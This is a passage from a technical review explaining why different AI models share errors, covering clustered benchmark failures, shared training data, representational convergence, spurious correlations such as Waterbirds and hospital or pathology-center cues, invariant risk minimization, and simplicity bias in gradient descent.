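| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time. The top models do much better because their errors cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries.

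The errors cluster much less by family. The four prompts in a family test the same skill, so a model that fails one because it lacks that skill should be likely to fail the other three. But for the top twelve models, the strict score was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would be if failures on the four prompts were unrelated. In most families where one of these models failed, it failed on just one prompt and got the other three right every time. This is evidence against a missing general skill, such as counting. The models could still have a narrower weakness. For example, a model that counts well may miscount when one object partly hides another, and only one of the four images may include such an overlap.

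Different models often failed on the same prompt within a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, so models from all three companies must have failed it. The 18 models answered that prompt wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 tries for the other three prompts combined. In families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

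These figures count failures without checking whether the models gave the same wrong answer, so they could mean only that one image was harder to read than related images. Across 19 types of task, though, the models tended to do worst where people did best. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, while counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks. The human scores include prompts that the team later removed, so only the order of the task types is comparable. This reversal also weakens Kohli's finding that shared difficulty explained just 6.8% of the gap between the nine models' majority vote and what independent voters would have achieved, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed.

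Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers by cause. It attributed about 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. It attributed about 8% to answering the familiar version of an altered question, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. Models make a similar error when they count the legs of animals in altered pictures. Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested, but a second model from another company assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

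More reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

The team used only prompts that had already made some model fail, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. The test can still show that weaknesses persist, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts. It also shows fast progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that played no part in choosing the prompts, had a strict score of 54.2%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

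### Why different models might make the same mistakes

Models may share errors because they learned from the same data, because they have similar designs and training objectives, or because some learned from the output of others. Capable models may also develop similar internal representations whatever their origins. Some questions may mislead any model.

Misleading questions explain only part of why models share errors. Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is, yet some pairs of models still shared more errors than others. The way the models wrote helped predict which pairs did. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how differently the two models in each pair arranged their text. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the average correlation was a modest −0.22. The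 measure does not show whether a difference in writing comes from data, design or later training.

Models from different makers may make the same mistakes because most language models learn from the public web. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models from different makers made similar errors about 300 writing systems, and attributes this to the web text that all four learned from. But such models usually also share other features, including the transformer architecture and training to predict the next word, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

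Experiments that change one factor at a time are better evidence. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard image classifier with others of about the same accuracy. Some differed from it only in their random starting point, and others in their training settings, architecture, objective or dataset. The number of pictures that only one model in a pair got right increased in that order, from models with a different starting point to models trained on a different dataset. Two models with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% reached 83.4% when combined, because each was often right where the other was wrong.

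This suggests that data is a major cause, at least for image classifiers. Its effect can't be fully separated from that of the training objective, because the pairs of models with the least similar errors usually differed in both. Architecture appears to matter less. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that replacing the transformer with another architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make language models' errors more diverse. Networks with different architectures may still rely on the same easy cues.

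A model trained on another model's output could copy its errors directly. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which is hard to explain without such copying. They knew of no public link between the two. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers, which rules out copying within a company but not between companies. Measuring how much copying adds to shared errors would require knowing how much model-written text each developer used, which developers rarely disclose.

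### Do representations converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so models that must do more tasks have fewer possible solutions. It also argues that larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best solution.

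Researchers compared pairs of models by finding, for each input in a set, the other inputs that each model represented most similarly, then counting how many of these neighbors the two models shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbors with each other. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models. Shared training examples cannot easily explain this, since the vision models had learned from images and the language models from text.

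Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. More features per layer raise the scores by chance, and more layers give more opportunities to find a good match. The paper corrects for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after randomly shuffling which caption goes with which image. After the correction, most of the trend toward a common overall layout disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were neighbors, but no longer on how far apart they were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction can itself remove the trend when applied to the best match across layers, so whether overall layouts converge remains an open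 question.

Even if representations do converge, that alone would not explain shared mistakes, since models that converged on an accurate picture of the world would make fewer errors. The common representation would also have to leave out or distort something the models need.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) offer some evidence that shared errors are already present in models' internal features. They trained simple classifiers to judge from these features whether a statement was true. Across 15 language models, the classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). Changing how a model turns its features into words would therefore probably not remove the overlap.

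Convergence could explain this result, but so could shared data, since models that learn from similar text may form similar features. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train equally accurate models on datasets that deliberately omit different material. If shared data is the cause, models should share errors mainly when their datasets have the same gaps.

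## When two rules fit the training data equally well

Models from different makers can share a mistake because their training data fit a wrong rule as well as the right one. The network that sorted stars and moons had this problem, since shape and position both predicted every training label. Let c(x) be the answer that the core feature gives for an input x, and s(x) the answer that a spurious cue gives. If both are right on everything the source produces, then

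c(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i

Eₙ(c) = Eₙ(s) = 0 for every sample size n

where Eₙ is again the average loss on n training examples. The second line holds for ten examples and for ten billion. Held-out data from the same source cannot separate the rules either. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. Only an example on which c and s disagree can break the tie.

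*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from epidemiology. In a simple model of an epidemic, β sets how fast infected people infect others, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 5% at the peak of the second. More accurate counts from the first weeks would improve the estimate of the growth rate but would not distinguish the two diseases, whereas data on how long patients stay infectious would.

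Real training data usually contain a few examples on which the two rules disagree. If these make up a share ε of the data, a sample of n contains about nε of them, so more data brings more evidence against the shortcut. But the shortcut's error rate on the training source is only ε, so a model that relies on it can still score very well. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove that even unlimited data may not help, because the rule with the lowest expected loss can be nearly perfect on the training source and still fail on a new source that differs only in how often each cue goes with each label.

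### Waterbirds

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 pictures.

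| Group | Training pictures | Right under a background-only rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | Yes |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | Yes |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | No |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | No |

A rule that looks only at the background would be right 95% of the time but never on the last two groups. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With ordinary training, a standard image network got every training picture right, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can stay high because waterbirds on land make up just 1.2% of the training mix, so a 40% error rate on them would lower it by less than half a point.

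The 56 exceptions should have counted against the background rule, but a large network can memorize them. "Judge by the bird" and "judge by the background and memorize the exceptions" both have a training error of zero, so they again fit the training data equally well. Sagawa and colleagues' other experiments support this explanation. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, before the network could fit everything, it was right on 93.8% of new pictures on average but on only 6.7% of the worst group, close to the 95% average and 0% worst-group accuracy of a pure background rule.

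Larger datasets with more exceptions can have the same problem. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. The 162,770 training pictures included 1,387 blond men, the smallest group. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, even though the smallest group was about 25 times larger than in Waterbirds. Over a thousand exceptions were not enough, but because the tasks differ, this comparison doesn't show how much the extra ones helped.

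Sagawa and colleagues got much better results from the same pictures by changing the objective. Their method, group DRO, minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average over all examples. On its own, it did not improve results on CelebA, because a network that has memorized the training examples has almost no loss in any group. They then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which makes memorizing harder. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

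The training pictures therefore held enough information to find a better rule, but the method needs someone to record the background of every training picture, or the sex of every person. (Retraining only the last layer can also recover much of the lost accuracy on Waterbirds, as a later section explains.)

Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds may come from incorrect labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds.

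### Same score, different behavior

When several rules do equally well on the training source, small chance differences in training can determine which one a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from cases where a spurious cue improves predictions on the training source. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. The ink can carry information that the rest of the picture lacks, so the best model for that source has to use it, and every well-trained model should share the flaw. If the cue adds no information, models with the same score may differ in how much they use it.

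To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. They did the same 30 times with BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other pictures, varying only its final training on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

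| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was little or no guide to its accuracy on the altered ones. Training on 300 million pictures made BiT much more accurate but did not remove the differences between seeds. Those differences were much smaller on the unaltered photographs in the last row, where another seed would change accuracy by well under a point.

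The medical example is a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values of the final training stage. The versions' scores varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the new type. The evidence comes from one new camera type and 287 pictures, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

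Researchers tested how much language models use associations between gender and profession as a shortcut. They made 100 versions of BERT that rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

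If models trained on the same data with different random seeds behave differently, the data didn't determine which rule they learned. But agreement between them doesn't show that the data did, because training may favor the same shortcut with every seed. The next section explains why this happens so often.

### Reading the hospital

This happens with medical images because a scan contains traces of the place where it was made. In a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, a pneumonia detector identified the hospitals that scans came from. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists a similar case, a hip-fracture model that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray.

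Adding data from a second hospital does not always help. Zech and colleagues found that training on two sources gave better average accuracy on a mixed test than training on either alone. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, instead measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine yes-or-no labels such as "pneumonia". For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one model on the first hospital's data and another on data from both. They tested both models on four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital. In 47 of 108 settings (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital.

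Compton and colleagues attribute this to differences between hospitals in how common each disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another. Within either collection, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict who has pneumonia. When the two are combined, an X-ray from the first is about five times as likely to show it, so the hospital becomes a useful cue. The hospital is also easy to detect. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the center of each image. A simple classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features of models trained to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from those models' training data.

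To check whether models used this cue, Compton and colleagues separated the patients whom a guess based on the hospital would label correctly from those it would label wrongly. In 37 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data did harm, accuracy rose for the patients the guess would label correctly and fell for the others, as one would expect if the models were using the hospital to predict disease.

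A simpler effect may contribute. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare lowers the disease's overall frequency in the training data, which could make a model report it less often everywhere. Accuracy on sick patients would then fall even if the model could not identify each patient's hospital. Compton and colleagues found that, for most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm when the disease was rarer there, which fits both explanations.

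They also tried balancing the data by removing X-rays, mostly of patients without the disease, from the hospital where the disease was rarer until it was equally common in both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful settings, but beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the other 61 settings, probably because it threw away data. When the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed, balanced data from two hospitals did worse than data from one in 16% of settings, down from 27%.

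### Medical centers in pathology models

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with dyes and examine them under a microscope. Laboratories differ in their dyes, procedures and scanners, so images of the same kind of tissue can look different. Many pathology systems now build on foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge collections of unlabeled tissue images. Developers then train a much smaller model on those features for a particular task.

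In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten public models on 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centers. A simple classifier using the models' features identified the center with 93 to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83%.

They also measured which of the two had more influence on the features. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated

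R = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same center)

added up over all patches. A value below 1 means that patches from the same center cluster more strongly than patches of the same cancer type. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a value of 1.2. Newer versions did not always improve, as Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and its predecessor 0.84.

The center a patch came from also influenced mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbors and, when the answer was wrong, checked which centers the misleading neighbors came from. By chance, a fifth would come from the same center as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbors did.

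*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a public benchmark, PathoROB, with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. Its revised score runs from 0 to 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). This is some evidence that larger datasets help, but the models also differ in design and in the variety of their data, so the correlation cannot show that quantity is the cause.

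More recent work suggests that nearly all of these models carry the center signal and differ mainly in how strongly it shapes their features. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on 20,400 patches of tissue with and without tumors. From the features, they could recover the center with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) of 91 to 100%. In the best model, 9% of patches had features closer to the other type of tissue from the same center than to the same type from another center. In the worst, 99% did. They could also recover the center with 91% accuracy from a comparison network trained only on ordinary photographs. The signal is therefore present even without training on tissue images, though it was easier to recover from most of the pathology models.

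A model can hold information about which center a slide came from without using it to make a diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers use this information. They trained classifiers on features that six foundation models extracted from tissue slides from two centers. They kept the number of training slides fixed and varied how closely the diagnosis matched the center. At one extreme, the two were unrelated. At the other, all slides with one diagnosis came from one center and all slides with the other diagnosis came from the second, so the two rules fit the training data equally well. In the test slides, diagnosis and center were always unrelated.

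Accuracy fell as the match between diagnosis and center became closer, substantially so for most combinations of model and dataset. CONCH and KEEP, two models that had learned from both images and text, performed well on breast cancer even when the match was very close. At the extreme, nothing in the training slides favored diagnosis over center, so this advantage must come from features the models had learned earlier. However, the breast cancer data included only 39 slides of the rarer type.

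Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that shifts and rescales features to remove differences between centers. It lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations and raised it in 14. When each diagnosis comes from only one center, such a correction cannot separate the effects of dye from those of disease.

Changing the foundation model itself has worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training that aims to make features less sensitive to dyes and scanners. This training raised the PathoROB score of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and only slightly changed how well the features separated tissue classes.

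### Breaking the tie with several sources

If a spurious cue is more reliable in some sources than in others, comparing sources can expose it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), usually shortened to IRM. It divides a model into a part Φ that turns the input into features and a part w that turns the features into an answer. With Rₖ for the expected loss in source k, IRM

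minimizes Σₖ Rₖ(w∘Φ), on the condition that the same w is the best one for Φ in every source.

In the earlier linear example, the right answer y was a core feature x plus random variation with variance 1, and the spurious feature s was y plus noise. If the noise has variance v, the best prediction gives s a weight of 1/(1 + v) and x the rest. With v = 1 in one source and v = 9 in another, the best weights on s are 0.5 and 0.1. Ordinary training on equal amounts of both gives s a compromise weight of 1/6. IRM rules out any such compromise because it is not the best weighting of x and s in either source. If Φ keeps only x, the best prediction is x in both sources, so the condition holds. If the noise had the same variance in both sources, however, IRM would not rule out using s.

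The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty that grows as w moves away from the best choice in each source. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits colored red or green. The color matched the label 80% of the time in one training source and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time throughout, because the researchers had deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the digits. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test and IRM reached 66.9%, not far from the 75% that shape alone allows.

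*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proved that the method has serious limits. For linear classifiers in the paper's statistical model, IRM needs more training sources than there are spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features can look equally reliable in all the sources, and IRM may prefer it to the core features because it gives a lower loss. A medical imaging study may have data from five hospitals, but each image could contain hundreds of spurious features. The paper also showed that a nonlinear model can almost satisfy IRM's penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on data sufficiently different from the training sources, where IRM was supposed to help.

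Yi and colleagues also criticize IRM and related penalties for not limiting the error under the kind of shift they study, and for requiring someone to record which source each example came from. They show that a model is safe from such shifts if, among examples with the same label, its output does not depend on the cue. For Waterbirds, this would mean treating waterbirds on land and on water alike.

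Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared it with ordinary training and other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven datasets, each with several sources, and allows the same amount of tuning for every method. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. One reason may be that tuning is difficult. On the colored digits, choosing settings using held-out data from the training sources would favor a model that uses color, because color is the better predictor in those sources.

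DomainBed only partly tests whether IRM can choose the right rule when two fit the training data equally well. In several of its datasets, the sources differ mainly in style, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and no particular cue points to the wrong answer. A poor result on those datasets is therefore weaker evidence of how IRM would perform on data like Waterbirds, which contains a misleading cue.

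Most of the DomainBed networks were first trained on ImageNet, and later work suggests that this earlier training matters. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods using more than 85,000 trained models. Training first on other data and adding altered copies of the training pictures each often gave large gains over ordinary training from scratch, but the best method varied with the dataset and the type of shift.

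## Why training settles on the easier cue

The Waterbirds training set includes waterbirds on land, which contradict the rule "judge by the background", yet networks trained on it in the ordinary way still relied on the background. This happens partly because the networks memorize the exceptions, and partly because of which feature they learn first. We can follow this step by step in a model with only two inputs.

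### A worked example

Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1. The core feature always equals y. The spurious feature equals 3y in 95% of the training examples (the majority) and −3y in the other 5% (the minority). The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. It would make no errors with a positive weight on the core feature and zero weight on the spurious one.

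An example's margin m is y times its score. It is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. Logistic regression minimizes the average of ln(1 + eᵐ′), where m′ = −m. This is the two-class form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss falls. Each example contributes

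(feature × y) / (1 + eᵐ)

to the gradient for a weight. All margins start at zero, so the divisor is 2, and the averages are

core feature: ½ × 1 = 0.5

spurious feature: ½ × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

After one step of size 1, the weights equal these numbers. Majority examples now have a margin of 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55, and minority examples have a margin of 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, so the model gets every minority example wrong.

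The spurious feature has the larger gradient because its values are three times as large, which outweighs the effect of its errors. If its values were ±1, its first gradient would be only 0.45, and the model would classify every example correctly after one step.

The gradients are averages, so they depend on the proportions of the two groups, not the number of examples. A thousand examples give the same first step as a billion in the same proportions. More data can still help indirectly, because engineers usually update the weights after each small batch and one pass through a larger dataset therefore contains more steps.

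| Steps taken | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |
| about 3,600 | 7.4 | 0.49 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

From the second step on, the misclassified minority examples push the spurious weight down and the core weight up. At step 23, the model begins to classify them correctly. The core weight then keeps growing, while the spurious weight levels off at ln(0.95/0.05)/6, or about 0.49. The spurious feature therefore matters less and less relative to the core feature, but the change is slow because each gain in confidence shrinks the next gradient. After about 3,600 steps, the spurious feature still contributes a fifth as much to the score as the core feature. Reducing that to a tenth takes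 about 5.7 million steps.

The leftover weight does no harm on these training examples, but it could on a new example with a faint core feature, such as a bird half hidden by reeds. After 3,600 steps, the model would misclassify such an example if the core feature had less than a fifth of its usual strength and the spurious feature pointed the other way.

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) prove a general version of this result for linear models trained in very small steps with a closely related loss. When the core feature looks the same in both groups, the spurious feature's share of the score falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The decline takes longer when the spurious feature is more reliable in training.

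### Skews in the training data

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance in numbers a statistical skew. To test whether it affects neural networks too, they made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates contain no new information, and both rules fit the enlarged set exactly as well as before. Yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and small color photographs. The enlarged photograph set had about nine times as many entries as the balanced one, but the network trained on it was less robust.

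They also describe a geometric skew, which affects a model even if training continues forever. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Up to a scaling factor, this is the model with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the worked example, that model ignores the spurious feature, but a small change in the data makes the model use it.

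Suppose some majority examples are hard, with a core feature of only 0.2y, while all minority examples have the full value y, and the spurious feature is ±1. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give the hard examples a margin of 1. A model with a weight of 5/3 on the core feature and 2/3 on the spurious one also gives every example a margin of at least 1, but its squared weights add up to only about 3.2, compared with 25 for the first model. Training therefore moves toward the second model. On a hard example with a misleading spurious feature, that model's margin is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so it misclassifies the example even though the sign of the core feature is always right.

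More data can remove this skew if it brings the missing cases. Once the minority includes examples as hard as those in the majority, the smallest weights that work are 5 and 0, and the model stops using the cue. The skew may be harder to remove in real images. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate two groups of handwritten digits kept growing as they added images, probably because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. A small minority therefore needs much smaller weights than the whole training set, so the model can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority and the core feature for the rest.

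Puli and colleagues made a related argument in 2023, attributing models' reliance on spurious features more to gradient descent and cross-entropy than to distribution shift. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps rewarding larger margins even after the model gets every answer right. Training can then favor a spurious feature that enlarges most margins, even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious one does not. The training objective is therefore part of the cause, and more data from the same source would not change that objective.

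The proofs cover linear models. Nagarajan and colleagues show that, in their simplified tasks, these models stop relying on the cue when both skews are absent, but they do not claim the skews explain every failure of a deep network. Deep networks also learn their own features, some of which take much longer to learn than others.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complicated ones. Researchers measure simplicity in different ways. In a 2020 study, Shah and colleagues counted how many straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes using one feature alone. By this measure, a feature that can separate the classes with a single straight cut is simpler than one that needs a zigzag.

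In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested how the difficulty of a cue affects whether a network uses it. They placed a small cue image above a small core image, and measured the difficulty of each as the average number of layers a network needed before its classification settled. They then trained a standard image network on each combination and tested it with the cue blanked out.

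| Core image (difficulty) | Cue (difficulty) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Airplane or car (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Airplane or car (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Airplane or car (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

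Both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, so the data favored neither. The networks barely used the cue when it was harder than the core feature. When it was easier, they mostly did little better than guessing once it was removed, although that result varied widely between runs. A spurious correlation therefore causes a failure only if the cue is also easier than the core feature for that particular model, as position was for the network that sorted stars and moons.

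An easy cue can also slow learning of the core feature. In the worked example, the core feature's gradient fell from 0.5 at the first step to 0.059 at the second, although its weight was still far too small. The majority examples, 95% of the data, already had a large margin because of the spurious feature, so they added almost nothing more to the gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues analyzed this effect, called gradient starvation, in a 2021 paper.

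The small model eventually recovered because it could not memorize the minority examples, so its errors on them kept pushing it toward the core feature. A large network can memorize these examples, as one did on Waterbirds, which leaves little error to push it toward a better rule.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) separated these two effects by training a small network on fresh examples at every step, so memorizing them would not help. Each input was a string of +1s and −1s. In one set of experiments, the label was the product of ten entries, and the cue was the product of four others. Longer products are harder to learn because no single entry helps predict the result. The cue matched the label in a fraction λ of the examples, so λ = 0.5 means no correlation.

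A simpler cue delayed the core feature more, and even a cue almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. Qiu and colleagues explain part of the delay with a short calculation. A model that uses only the cue does best when its confidence matches the cue's reliability. Majority examples, a share λ of the data, then contribute in proportion to 1 − λ, and minority examples, a share 1 − λ, contribute in proportion to λ. The core feature's gradient is therefore proportional to

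λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

compared with ½ when the cue is uncorrelated with the label. The ratio is 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.19 for a cue that is right 95% of the time and 0.04 for one that is right 99% of the time.

With unlimited data and enough training, the network in these experiments eventually learned the core rule perfectly even at 99%, though the easy cue delayed it. Real training runs for a limited number of steps on a limited dataset, and Qiu and colleagues found that when data were limited, slower learning of the core feature went with worse results. The network also kept the features for a strong cue after it had learned the core rule.

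Some methods try to exploit simplicity bias. They train a model briefly, assume that the examples it still gets wrong are the ones that contradict the cue, and give those examples more weight in a second round of training. Qiu and colleagues found that this identified the contradicting examples well when the cue was much easier to learn than the core feature. When the two were closer in difficulty, the network learned both at once. The overlap between the selected examples and those that contradicted the cue then stayed below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy on the worst group did not improve.

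### Generative classifiers

Gradient starvation happens because an ordinary classifier can reach a low training loss without using most of the input. It learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, so once it can predict the label from the background, the shape of the bird adds little. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of an input given a label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the highest p(x|y)p(y), where p(y) is how common the label is. It has to model the whole picture of a waterbird, both the bird and the water.

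Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, using models that generate images and text. For images, they added noise to a picture, had the model estimate the noise once under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they chose the label under which the model gave the words the highest probability. The table compares this method with ordinary training on five datasets. Depending on the dataset, "Hard cases" are the group where the model does worst, data from a new hospital, or the region where it does worst in later satellite images.

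| Dataset | Ordinary: familiar data | Ordinary: hard cases | Generative: familiar data | Generative: hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Hair color in portraits | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tumor tissue | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Land use in satellite images | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
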